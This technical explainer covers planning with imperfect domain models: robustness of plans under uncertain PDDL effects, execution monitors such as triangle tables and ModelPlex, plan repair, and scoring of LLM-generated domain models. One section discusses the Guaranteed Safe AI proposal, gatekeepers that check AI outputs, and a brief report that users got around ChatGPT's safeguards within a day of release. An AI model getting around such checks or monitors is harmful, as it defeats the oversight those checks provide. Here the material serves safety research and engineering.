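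The condition that the goal stays reachable rules out many practical problems. CMAX discovers an error in the model by executing the action, so the robot must be able to continue afterwards. The PR2 could still put the dumbbell down after failing to lift it, but a robot that drops a glass can't try another route. In the delivery truck example, every path to P2 uses the road between D and B, so if that road is closed, the guarantee no longer applies after the first failed attempt.

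CMAX also records each error only for the exact state in which it occurred. In the delivery problem, 16 of the 48 states have the truck at D and differ only in where the packages are. A truck that has found the road closed may try it again after loading a package, even with a detour available, because loading changes the state. For large problems, Vemula and colleagues extend each penalty to all states within a certain distance. This reduces the number of attempts, but it requires a path that stays more than that distance from every known error.

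*CMAX++* (2020) covers tasks that a robot repeats, and its guarantee holds even if every path to the goal includes a known error. For example, the only road to B may be icy, so that the truck slides but still arrives. The guarantee instead requires the model to be optimistic, meaning that the lowest cost of reaching the goal in the model is never higher than the true lowest cost. The robot then reaches the goal within $|S|^3$ steps in each repetition. By the relaxation argument, a model with only positive conditions is optimistic if its only errors are missing preconditions and missing delete effects. CMAX++ can therefore work with the errors that lead an ordinary planner to return negative plans, as long as it is acceptable for the robot to fail and try again.

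## Certifying a plan when parts of the model are uncertain

CMAX detects an error only when the robot acts on it, but modellers often know beforehand which lines of a file they are unsure about. For example, someone who has never watched the depot gate may not know whether it closes behind a truck. In standard PDDL, an effect is either in the file or not, so the modeller has to guess, and the plan is then certified as if the guess were a fact.

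Garland and Lesh (2002), in *Plan Evaluation with Incomplete Action Descriptions*, instead let the modeller state explicitly which actions have incomplete descriptions. In later work, the modeller marks individual preconditions and effects as *possible*, and a model with such marks is an *incomplete domain model*. Robertson (2012), in *Planning in Incomplete Domains*, puts doubtful effects on a separate line:

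```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - place)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to) (gate-open))
  :effect (and (at ?t ?to) (not (at ?t ?from)))
  :poss-effect (not (gate-open)))
```

The mark means that whether driving closes the gate is unknown, not random. The real gate either closes after every drive or never does. Robertson's own example is a printer module whose manufacturer doesn't specify whether A4 paper jams it. If A4 paper does jam the module, it will do so every time, so trying again won't help.

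### Eight models of one delivery

Suppose only P1 has to reach D, and the depot accepts a package only if the driver has announced it by phone. The plan has five actions: drive from D to A, load P1, announce P1, drive back to D, and unload P1. Every drive requires an open gate, and the gate is open at the start. The modeller is unsure about three details:

- `drive` may close the gate.
- `announce` may open the gate, because the clerk who takes the call may press the button.
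- `load` may require the package to have a label. P1 has one, and no action removes it.

Each mark is either real or not, so $K$ marks give $2^K$ complete models. Here there are eight.

| Driving closes the gate | The call opens the gate | Loading needs a label | Result of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Works |
| Yes | Yes | No | Works |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fails at the return drive |
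| Yes | No | No | Fails at the return drive |
| No | Yes | Yes | Works |
| No | Yes | No | Works |
| No | No | Yes | Works |
| No | No | No | Works |

Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, define the *robustness* of a plan $\pi$ as the total probability of the complete models $M_i$ in which it reaches the goal:

$$R(\pi) = \sum_{i\,:\,\pi \text{ works in } M_i} \Pr(M_i).$$

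If all eight models are equally likely, the robustness is 6/8, or 0.75.

The modeller can also give each mark its own probability. Suppose the gate closes with probability 0.8, the clerk opens it with probability 0.9, and loading needs a label with probability 0.3. If the marks are independent, the two failing models have probabilities $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.024$ and $0.8 \times 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.056$, so the robustness is 0.92. If the clerk opens the gate with probability only 0.2, the robustness falls to 0.36, and the label makes no difference in either case.

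It is a strong assumption that the marks are independent. If the probabilities are again one half, but only depots with self-closing gates employ a clerk to open them, then the first two marks are either both real or both unreal, and the plan always works. If instead exactly one of the two is real, the robustness is 0.5. Nguyen and colleagues discuss correlated marks but develop their method for independent ones.

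The robustness value also depends on what happens after a failed step. Nguyen and colleagues assume that an action without its preconditions leaves the state unchanged and the plan continues. This gives a robustness of 0.75 in one of their examples, but it would be 0.5 under the usual rule, where an impossible action ends the plan. Their rule suits a robot that can continue after a failed grasp. It doesn't change the truck's result, because a truck stuck outside the gate can't unload at D.

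### Certifying the whole set of models

A plan with robustness 1 works in every complete model, so one certificate can cover the whole set. If preconditions and goals only require facts to be true, one run of the validator is enough. We run it on the most pessimistic model, in which every possible precondition and delete effect is real and no possible add effect is. By the relaxation argument, a plan that is valid in this model is valid in all the others.

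The five-action plan fails this check. If the driver has the remote control from the earlier example, adding `open-gate` before the return drive makes the plan pass and raises its robustness from 0.75 to 1.

Often there is no such action. Robertson warns that the pessimistic model may have few plans or none, as in the printer example, where a jam would block the next sheet. The most optimistic model is no better a guide, because a plan that is valid in it may work in only one of the $2^K$ models. Between these extremes, one has to calculate the plan's robustness.

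### How planners find robust plans

Nguyen and colleagues translate the task into *conformant probabilistic planning*, where the planner is uncertain about the initial state and can't observe anything while the plan runs. Each mark becomes a hidden fact that never changes, such as "driving closes the gate". The initial state becomes $2^K$ possible initial states, one for each possible model, with that model's probability. Each action gets a separate conditional effect for every combination of truth values of its marks, so `drive`, which has one mark, gets two. A plan reaches the goal in the translated task with probability at least $\rho$ exactly when its robustness in the original task is at least $\rho$.

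In one test, robots from up to five manufacturers had to load heavy containers, and each manufacturer's robots had a 70% chance of being too weak. Two robots from the same manufacturer are either both strong enough or both too weak, so only adding a robot from a different manufacturer improves the odds. Robots from $k$ manufacturers succeed with probability $1 - 0.7^k$. With five manufacturers available, raising the required robustness from 0.3 to 0.4 lengthened the plan from 48 actions to 66 and the search from about four minutes to nine. The longer plan used all five manufacturers because the planner ignored action costs, although two manufacturers would have been enough, with a robustness of 0.51.

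DeFault, the planner that Weber and Bryce (2011) present in *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains*, works on the incomplete model directly. It attaches to each fact a formula describing the models in which the fact is false. Let $c$ mean that driving closes the gate and $o$ that the call opens it. For the fact that the gate is open, DeFault would compute:

1. At the start, the gate is open in every model, so the formula is "never".
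2. After the drive to A, the gate is closed if $c$.
3. After the call, it is closed if $c \land \neg o$.

The return drive needs an open gate, so the plan fails if $c \land \neg o$ holds. This formula is true in two of the eight models.

With three marks we can count by hand, but 30 marks give over a billion models, and some of Weber and Bryce's test problems had up to 10,000 marks. Counting the cases that satisfy an arbitrary formula is intractable. A *binary decision diagram* stores the formula as a branching graph. Counting is quick once the diagram is built, but the diagram can grow exponentially.

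DeFault can therefore count causes of failure instead of models. A *prime implicant* is a combination of circumstances that is enough to make the plan fail, but would not be enough if any of them were removed. The truck plan's only prime implicant is that the gate closes and the call doesn't open it. DeFault ranks plans with fewer single-circumstance causes higher, and breaks ties by the number of two-circumstance causes, and so on. This ranking can put the plan that is more likely to fail first. If all models are equally likely, a plan with one single-circumstance cause fails in half of them, while a plan with four two-circumstance causes that share no circumstances fails in $1 - (3/4)^4$, or 68%, but DeFault ranks the second plan higher.

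Weber and Bryce compared DeFault with a version that ignores the marks and assumes everything will turn out well. The table shows how many problems each solved within 20 minutes. The DeFault results are for the version that limits causes to one circumstance.

| Domain | Ignoring the marks | DeFault |
|---|---|---|
| Printer | 403 | 262 |
| Bridges (collecting treasure on a grid) | 374 | 244 |
| Barter World (trading items to travel) | 465 | 394 |
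| Pathways (chemical reactions in cells) | 509 | 175 |
| Total | 1,751 | 1,075 |

DeFault's plan worked in more models 629 times and in fewer models 155 times, but DeFault solved 39% fewer problems. The version with exact counting solved 1,005 problems, and its plans were better than those of the version in the table about as often as they were worse. Exact counting may have helped so little because DeFault looks mainly for short plans and uses robustness to choose between otherwise similar options. POND, a conformant probabilistic planner, solved 232 of the translated problems.

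A practical compromise is to run DeFault first, fall back on an ordinary planner if DeFault finds no plan, and then calculate the robustness of the resulting plan. Weber and Bryce also built an agent that learns from its failures which marks are real.

### Errors that nobody marked

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the real model is one of the $2^K$ completions. If the modeller forgot the fuel tank, the tank is missing from every completion, and a plan with robustness 1 can still leave the truck stranded. However high the robustness is, the assumption list must therefore keep its final item, that nothing else prevents the truck from driving.

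Let $q$ be the probability that the real model is among the completions, and suppose that, if it is, the plan succeeds with probability $R$, its robustness. The plan's overall chance of success then lies between $qR$ and $qR + (1-q)$. For $R = 0.92$ and $q = 0.9$, that is between 83% and 93%. With the same $q$, even $R = 1$ guarantees only a 90% chance of success, and nobody has a good way to estimate $q$.

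Marks can also push the planner towards the parts of the model that received the least attention. Suppose a modeller records three doubts about the road to B but copies the ferry's description from an old file without checking it. The ferry has no marks, so a planner that maximises robustness will treat it as certain and send the truck that way. A missing mark may mean that someone checked the line or that nobody did, so the file should record which.

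*Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) addresses the case where the model is missing knowledge and the planner has no indication of the gap. The method infers candidate models from examples of people solving the task, gives each a weight, and looks for the plan that succeeds in candidates with the highest total weight. The candidates can include a predicate that the original model lacked. The method may therefore add the missing fuel tank if the example drivers stopped to refuel, but not if every example trip was short.

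### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes certificates of this kind for AI systems in general. In this proposal, a *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a bound on the probability of violating the specification. These correspond to the domain model, the safety requirement and the plan validator, and the proof or bound likewise holds only relative to the world model.

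Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the world model to include Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Bayesian uncertainty is expressed as probabilities over different models, like the weights on the truck's marks. When the uncertainty is Knightian, there are no probabilities, so the proof has to hold for every model in a set, as it does for a plan with robustness 1. They suggest using Knightian uncertainty for people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model would list what a person might do, and the verifier would check each possibility.

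They argue for this because tests can't rule out failures that the testers didn't find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A million safe miles in a self-driving car are evidence about similar roads and drivers, but other people may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. They also point out that in the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, compared with under 0.4% after engineers understood the theory better. This comparison supports using models, but not necessarily proofs, since bridge engineers also rely on safety margins and inspections.

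Model error weakens a safety guarantee more as the plan gets longer. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan proved safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in the world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, this bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. The value of $\epsilon$ must hold for the steps the system actually chooses. An average error rate over all possible steps would be too low if the system, like the planners described earlier, tends to choose steps where the model is wrong.

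### Can anyone build the world model?

Critics doubt that an adequate model of an open environment is possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who wrote that it may be impossible even to identify which features of the environment a model needs. This is the problem of the missing fuel tank on a much larger scale. (Seshia also co-wrote the 2024 proposal.) Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues more specifically, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that the biological models some proposals require are far beyond present science.

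In one of their three replies, Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model can include uncertainty about itself, which weakens the guarantee appropriately. Like the marks, this accounts only for doubts that somebody has put into the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would show that accurate world models are possible. But a harmful plan needs accurate predictions only along its own path, whereas a safety proof has to cover every path that could lead to harm. People also might not be able to check an accurate model inside an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against interpretability.

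Their remaining reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true or that the resulting guarantee will be strong enough to justify the work.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can *over-approximate* the world, which means allowing everything that can really happen and perhaps more. For example, it might state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A safety proof establishes that no harmful state is reachable, so it needs such a model for the same reason as the proof that no truck can reach B after the flood. (The essay calls this model "sound". In Aineto and Scala's terms it is complete.)

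The model must allow for enough possible behaviours to include the real one, but not so many that no plan can be certified. If the depot's model lets the gate open or close at any moment, it covers whatever the real gate does, but no delivery plan is certain to work. The essay proposes testing each protein of a virus against each protein on the surface of a human cell, to check whether any viral protein could let the virus in. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, which may be acceptable. The check still requires reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and a DNA synthesiser would need other checks for genes that encode toxins.

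One reader, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible, and another asked how anyone would over-approximate human psychology. Runtime monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model and a monitor can check whether the model still fits. The first reader, however, considered monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. The essay concedes much of this criticism. It recommends the approach for areas with solid scientific understanding, such as power grids and supply chains, and not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

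### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs before they take effect. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so training specialised ones for the programme no longer seemed worthwhile. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

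The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, with £22 million in funding, to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. It gives urgency and the pace of AI as its reasons, not the difficulty of world models. But the change moves the work to where that difficulty is smallest, because a program's behaviour follows from its code far more directly than a truck's follows from a PDDL file. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have still broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs didn't cover.

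Some physical projects from the first round continue. The one closest to the depot concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their processes.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on AI agents based on language models and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for whole tasks. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions from a learned model aren't enough to establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory or the way the system carries out its decisions.

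Ammann expects AI to make finding proofs much easier, and argues that trust will then depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still understand and audit. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, is funding tools that help people do this by looking for hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

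## Monitoring the model's assumptions during execution

The crew carrying out a plan can check many of the assumptions behind the plan's certificate, including some that nobody could check beforehand. *Execution monitoring* means comparing the world with the model while the plan runs. The simplest monitors check one action at a time. *GenPlanX. Generation of Plans and Execution* (2025) describes a system that turns PDDL plans into program code and checks whether each action had its expected effects. For example, after reading a data file, the system checks that the result is a data table. If an action fails, the system replans.

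Such local checks can find trouble late or not at all. Suppose someone takes P2 away from B just before step 5 of the delivery plan, in which the truck leaves the depot to fetch it. The only preconditions of step 5 are that the truck is at D and that a road leads to B, so the truck makes the trip for nothing. If someone instead removes P1 from D after its delivery, every later check succeeds because no remaining action has a precondition involving P1, and the plan ends without reaching the goal.

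*HelpMeOut* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on errors of this kind. Its benchmark has 20,000 simulated household episodes, 12,000 of which contain an error, such as forgetting to stir the coffee. Only substitutions, such as using a fork as a spoon, violate a precondition. About 42% of the errors are omissions, which a monitor can confirm only when the person declares the task finished. The monitors that used a symbolic model mostly detected at the end that a task was incomplete and couldn't identify the kind of error.

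A monitor could compare the whole state with the predicted one after every action. It would detect both missing packages, but it would also raise an alarm if the road between D and A closed after P1 was delivered, even though the truck would no longer need that road.

### Working backwards from the goal

A better monitor checks exactly the facts that the rest of the plan needs. Let $C$ be the set of facts that must be true after action $a$. If $a$ makes none of them false, the facts that must be true before it are

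$$R(C,a) = (C \setminus \mathrm{add}(a)) \cup \mathrm{pre}(a).$$

We remove what the action supplies and add what it requires. This is called *regression*. The table applies regression to the last three steps of the delivery plan, starting from the plan's goal.

| Point in the plan | Facts the rest of the plan needs | Preconditions of the next action |
|---|---|---|
| After step 8 | P1 at D, P2 at D | |
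| Before step 8, unload P2 at D | P1 at D, P2 in T, T at D | P2 in T, T at D |
| Before step 7, drive T from B to D | P1 at D, P2 in T, T at B, road B–D | T at B, road B–D |
| Before step 6, load P2 at B | P1 at D, P2 at B, T at B, road B–D | P2 at B, T at B |

Unloading P2 makes "P2 at D" true, so that fact drops out. "P1 at D" stays in every row because none of these actions makes it true. If all the facts in a row are true, the rest of the plan is valid from the current state, whatever else has changed.

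One step earlier, before the truck leaves for B, the set still contains "P2 at B". A monitor that checks this condition can prevent the wasted trip if someone at B can confirm by phone whether P2 is there. The road between D and A isn't in any of these sets, so its closure causes no alarm.

### Triangle tables

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored these conditions in a *triangle table*. For the last three steps, the table looks like this if we leave out facts that nothing needs:

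| Needed by | True beforehand | Added by loading | Added by driving | Added by unloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load P2 at B | T at B, P2 at B | | | |
| Drive T from B to D | T at B, road B–D | | | |
| Unload P2 at D | | P2 in T | T at D | |
| Goal | P1 at D | | | P2 at D |

To find what the plan needs from the drive onwards, we take the drive's row and all the rows below it, but only the columns for what happened before the drive. This rectangle, called a *kernel*, contains "T at B", "road B–D", "P2 in T" and "P1 at D", the same four facts we found by regression.

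After every action, PLANEX, the program that carried out plans on the researchers' robot, checked the kernels backwards from the goal and carried out the action for the first true kernel it found. This let the robot skip actions that had become unnecessary and repeat actions that had failed. For example, if P2 slips off the truck during loading, the kernel for driving is false but the one for loading is still true, so the crew loads P2 again.

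If no kernel was true, PLANEX called the planner. This can happen even after a helpful change. If a colleague brings P2 to the depot while the truck is still at A, no kernel is true, because every remaining part of the plan requires either P2 to be at B or in the truck, or P1 to be at D already. The planner then has to find the obvious plan of loading P1, driving back and unloading it.

Fikes and colleagues noted that a robot could avoid many of these problems by replanning after every action, but this was too slow. Their planner took 3 to 14 minutes on each of four test problems.

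Regression is harder if the model has derived predicates. Suppose an inspection requires package P1 to be located at D, which is true whether the package is in the yard or on a truck parked there. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) chooses a set of basic facts that made the derived fact true in the planned state, such as the package being in the yard. These facts are sufficient but not always necessary, so the monitor may raise a false alarm when the package is on the truck. The method reduced the number of variables to monitor by up to 70%. In several domains, the monitor recovered from more than half of the unexpected changes without replanning.

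Regression doesn't help if the observations are unreliable. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) notes that vision-language models' answers can change drastically from one image to the next, so comparing observed and expected states can cause constant replanning. It proposes replanning only if the plan has become improbable, the next action seems unsafe, or the plan has ended without success.

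### ModelPlex

A true kernel guarantees that the rest of the plan is valid in the model, but the next action may not behave as modelled. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) checks whether machines under continuous control behave as modelled. It derives a monitor from a model already proved safe, together with a proof that the monitor is correct.

Their example is a water tank that holds at most $m$ litres. At least every $\varepsilon$ seconds, a controller measures the amount of water $x$ and sets the flow $f$ in litres per second, which is negative when the tank drains. The model allows any flow with $-1 \le f \le (m-x)/\varepsilon$. The tank then can't overflow, because after $\varepsilon$ seconds it contains at most $x + \varepsilon(m-x)/\varepsilon = m$ litres.

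The monitor compares consecutive measurements. If $x^+$ is the new amount, $f^+$ the chosen flow and $t^+$ the time since the last measurement, it checks that

$$-1 \le f^+ \le \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}, \quad x^+ = x + f^+t^+, \quad x \ge 0, \quad x^+ \ge 0, \quad 0 \le t^+ \le \varepsilon.$$

To derive this formula, ModelPlex starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. A theorem prover simplifies the statement as far as it can without the measured values. The conditions it can't prove in advance become the monitor, and checking them with real measurements completes the proof for the current run.

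If the system starts in a state that the safety proof covers and every pair of measurements passes, every measured state is safe. This follows by the same induction as for the delivery plan, but the monitor checks each step after it happens, so we don't have to assume that the step goes as modelled.

Measurements can reveal a deviation from the model too late. Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, contains 95, and the controller measures it every ten seconds. The model allows a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If the controller commands 0.8, a *controller monitor* rejects the command before the valve moves. But if the controller commands 0.5 and the pipe delivers 0.6, the tank overflows before the next measurement. ModelPlex therefore also derives a *prediction monitor*, which checks whether a deviation within a stated limit could make the next state unsafe. With a limit of 0.1 litres per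 second, it would allow a commanded flow of at most 0.4.

The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The model has a correct safety proof, and the system starts in a state that the proof covers.
- The sensors are accurate, or their errors stay within limits that the model includes.
- The monitor runs often enough, and the real system stays within the stated deviation between checks.
- There is a fallback action that is proved safe and takes effect in time, such as closing the inlet.

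*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to uncertain sensors and to actuators that don't follow commands exactly. It also distinguishes two kinds of recovery. A fallback can replace a bad command before it reaches the machine, but a physical deviation can be detected only through its effects. The proof of recovery from a physical deviation assumes that the fallback acts from the start of the deviation.

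The modeller also has to choose the tolerances. A real tank will rarely satisfy $x^+ = x + f^+t^+$ exactly, so a monitor without tolerances would trigger the fallback all the time. If violations are still frequent with reasonable tolerances, the model probably needs revising.

### Chance failures and wrong models

When a monitor detects a mismatch, the crew can try again, make a new plan, stop, or revise the model. Trying again makes sense if the failure was probably due to chance and another attempt is safe. PLANEX's rule doesn't distinguish chance failures from lasting ones. If P2 is bolted to the floor, the kernel for loading stays true, so PLANEX repeats the attempt forever.

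Suppose loading fails by chance with probability $p$, while an unmet precondition missing from the model would make it fail every time. Let $q$ be the probability, before the first attempt, that there is such a lasting cause. After $k$ independent failures in a row, it becomes

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)p^k}.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $q = 0.01$, this probability is 17% after one failure, 80% after two and 99% after three. One retry is therefore reasonable, but after the second failure the crew should look for a cause.

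An action's result may differ from what the model predicted because of an event that nobody saw, even if the action descriptions are correct. In May 2005, the operators of NASA's Mars rover Opportunity noticed that it was moving less than expected. They couldn't fully see its surroundings, but they concluded that it was stuck in loose soil and planned how to get it out.

*DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) automates this kind of reasoning. The program starts with the history the model predicted and changes it until it agrees with the observations. It can add an unseen event, remove a predicted event, or assume a different initial value for a hidden fact. For example, if a rover hasn't moved, the program can remove the predicted movement and assume there was a pit at the rover's location from the start. It ranks explanations with fewer changes higher.

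They compared an agent that uses this program with one that only replans, on 25 simulated rover problems and 25 simulated satellite problems. With the program, the share of goals achieved rose from 65.3% to 78.7% for rovers and from 52.5% to 76.0% for satellites. The program can only use events that the modeller has described, and it relies on those descriptions being right.

### Learning by experiment

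The crew can test an action description that may be wrong. Gil (1996), in *Planning Experiments*, presents EXPO, a program that checks the known preconditions before each action and the known effects afterwards. In one example, a machine grinds a metal part and leaves it rough, although all the known preconditions are true. EXPO then treats a missing precondition as a possible cause.

The candidates for the missing precondition are facts that were true whenever grinding worked. They might include that the machine had cutting fluid, that the part was made of wood, or that it had no holes. To test a candidate, EXPO plans how to make it true along with the known preconditions, then grinds again. If the surface is smooth this time, EXPO adds the candidate to the model.

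There are typically 50 to 100 candidates for a missing precondition, so the order in which EXPO tests them matters. It first tests facts about objects involved in the action, preconditions of similar actions, and facts common to all past successes. In a robot domain with 20% of the preconditions missing, these three rules together reduced the number of experiments needed for ten failures from 332 to 17. In a manufacturing domain with 30% of the model missing, the share of test plans that worked rose from 1 in 20 to 19 in 20 after 100 training problems.

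EXPO looks for missing effects in a similar way. If the truck returns to the depot and finds the gate closed, either driving away or loading P1 could have closed it. The driver can find out which by checking the gate after leaving and again after loading. This is easier than repairing the model from recorded plans that fit both explanations.

Experiments can interfere with the task. For example, a goal that mentions only one hole doesn't rule out drilling test holes in a customer's part, even though the customer will object to them. EXPO's users can therefore forbid experiments with certain objects and with irreversible actions, but they have to specify which actions are irreversible. Gil also assumes that observations are reliable, actions are deterministic and no outside events occur. If a colleague sometimes closes the gate, which is an outside event, EXPO may wrongly attribute the failure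 to the truck.

*EMPIRIC* (2026) gives a robot more choices when a skill fails or an expected outcome is more likely false than true. The robot stops and can then change the plan, gather information, update its estimates of physical quantities, or edit its simulator. For instance, if two supposedly glued blocks come apart when it lifts one, that contradicts its model of glue. Experiments and ordinary work use the same limited budget of steps.

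### Repairing the plan

If the model is right but the state has changed, the crew needs a new plan for what remains. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025) tests three programs for repairing hierarchical plans, using 70 problems with 50 random disturbances each. SHOPFixer records which steps depend on which facts, so it can detect a future failure as soon as a disturbance occurs. IPyHOPPER instead simulates the rest of the plan.

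Simulation was generally faster on small problems, but SHOPFixer did better on many of the larger ones. On the largest Mars rover problem, SHOPFixer repaired every plan within the five-minute limit, while IPyHOPPER repaired 36%. On the three largest problems in a manufacturing domain, SHOPFixer repaired every plan and IPyHOPPER repaired 72% to 78%.

The third program, Rewrite, requires that the actions already carried out, together with the new ones, form a plan that the domain's rules could have produced from the start. Suppose a satellite's instrument loses its calibration just before an observation. The rules allow calibration only as preparation for an observation, so Rewrite can't plan two calibrations in a row and finds no repair. The other two programs plan a second calibration.

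### Damage and missing symbols

Some disturbances can't be repaired. In the rover tests, a lost connection between two places could leave part of the map unreachable. The researchers also had to add a "reset" action to the manufacturing domain, because otherwise many disturbances would have made the goal impossible. A real depot may have no such action. If an overloaded truck breaks its axle, a monitor can only report the damage. The crew should therefore check most carefully just before any action it can't reverse, even if checking that carefully at every step would be impractical.

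A monitor also can't check a fact that the model has no symbol for. If the model has no fluent for fuel, all the facts in a kernel can be true when the truck leaves B with an almost empty tank. The monitor detects only that the truck doesn't arrive at D. EXPO couldn't propose fuel as a missing precondition until someone added a predicate for it.

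## Judging domain models written by language models

EXPO could test fuel only after a person had added a predicate for it. A language model can propose such predicates itself or write a whole domain model from a description of the depot in ordinary language. In the usual arrangement, the language model turns the description into PDDL, a planner solves the resulting problem, and a validator approves the plan.

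The validator has no access to the description. If the depot manager writes that the truck carries one package at a time and the language model leaves this rule out, the planner may return the plan that keeps P1 on board while the truck fetches P2. The validator approves this plan even though it breaks the manager's rule, because nobody has compared the file with the manager's text.

### Five measures

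Researchers usually judge a generated model by comparing it with a *reference model*, which an expert wrote for the same application. They use five measures.

| Measure | What it misses |
|---|---|
| The file parses | Any wrong precondition or effect in correct syntax |
| A planner finds a plan | Missing preconditions and delete effects, which usually make it easier to find a plan |
| The generated model's plans work in the reference model | Unnecessary restrictions, as long as some plan remains |
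| The reference model's plans work in the generated model | Missing preconditions, and usually missing delete effects |
| The actions match the reference line by line | How much harm each difference does, and whether a different wording means the same |

The third and fourth measures form a two-way check, and both are necessary. For example, suppose one version of the delivery model has no load limit and another lets the truck carry only one package at a time. Of the six optimal plans in the version without a limit, only the two in which the truck never carries both packages at once are valid in the other.

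| Correct model | Generated model | Generated plans that work in the correct model | Correct plans that work in the generated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One package at a time | No limit | 2 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| No limit | One package at a time | 2 of 2 | 2 of 6 |

The generated model is too permissive in the first row, which only the third measure detects, and too strict in the second row, which only the fourth measure detects.

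The two-way check can only catch errors that the test problems expose. The earlier `drive` action with the reversed road precondition passes in both directions if every road in the test problems is two-way. The two models also need matching action names and parameters, because otherwise the plans of one can't be interpreted in the other.

Matching the actions line by line doesn't need any test problems, but the score can be misleading. If the generated `drive` lacks its delete effect, its effects have a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, so their $F_1$ score is 0.67. Averaged over the three delivery actions, the score is 0.89 for effects and 1 for preconditions, yet all 20 optimal plans of that model fail in the world.

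### Parse rates and matching actions

*Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models* (Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, ICAPS 2026) compares three ways of generating a domain. It tests nine language models on about 100 domains, with a parser returning its error messages to the model up to three times. The table shows scores averaged over the nine models, where 100 is a perfect match.

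| Method | Parses at first | Parses after corrections | Preconditions ($F_1$) | Effects ($F_1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file at once | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| One action at a time | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| Parameters, preconditions and effects separately | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6 | 70.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4, writing one action at a time, produced a readable file for 99% of the domains, but its preconditions scored only 69.4. Some of the differences may be harmless, but we can't tell because Tantakoun and colleagues didn't test any plans.

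Corrections can also make a file worse. When GPT-4.1 had to pass a syntax check after every step, its final precondition scores fell by four to five points, because it often simplified actions until they parsed. Deleting a rejected precondition is an easy way to make an action parse. The correction prompts also left out the original description, so GPT-4.1 couldn't check its changes against it.

### Plans that work in only one model

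*ALPSBench* applied the two-way check to 24 newly written domains that language models couldn't have memorised, eight at each of three levels of difficulty. Nine language models received the types, the predicates and each action's name and parameters, and wrote the preconditions and effects. When given a one-line summary of each action and up to three rounds of corrections, three of the nine produced a readable file for every domain.

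The 16 easier domains had two test problems each. For every problem, a planner generated the top 100 plans from the generated model and from the reference model, and VAL ran each plan in the other model. The two models counted as equivalent only if every plan from each was valid in the other. Under this strict standard, the best result was five equivalent domains out of 16, from GPT-5 mini.

The eight hardest domains use features that this planner doesn't support, so the researchers compared one plan from each model on four problems per domain. GPT-OSS 120B did best, with plans that worked in both directions on 34.4% of the problems. Across all nine language models, the most common fault was that the generated model was too permissive.

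Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, found the same tendency in domain models for aerial robots. They wrote 30 domains for tasks such as delivery, inspection and watering, with nine problems each. Their method generates one action at a time, guided by an example of a similar action from another domain. They tested it with GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-Chat, and corrected by hand any syntax errors that remained after several attempts.

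In the best case, a planner solved 95.19% of the 270 problems. But the reference plans worked in the generated models more often than the generated plans worked in the reference models, as we would expect if the generated models were missing preconditions. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, the planner could solve a larger share of the problems with its models, but the scores in both directions of this check fell slightly, so the change was an improvement only in the share of problems solved.

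Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that the preconditions are missing because people usually say what an action does and leave its conditions implicit. For example, people rarely write that a driver must be at the depot to unload there. By the relaxation argument, a planner will then tend to choose plans that rely on these omissions.

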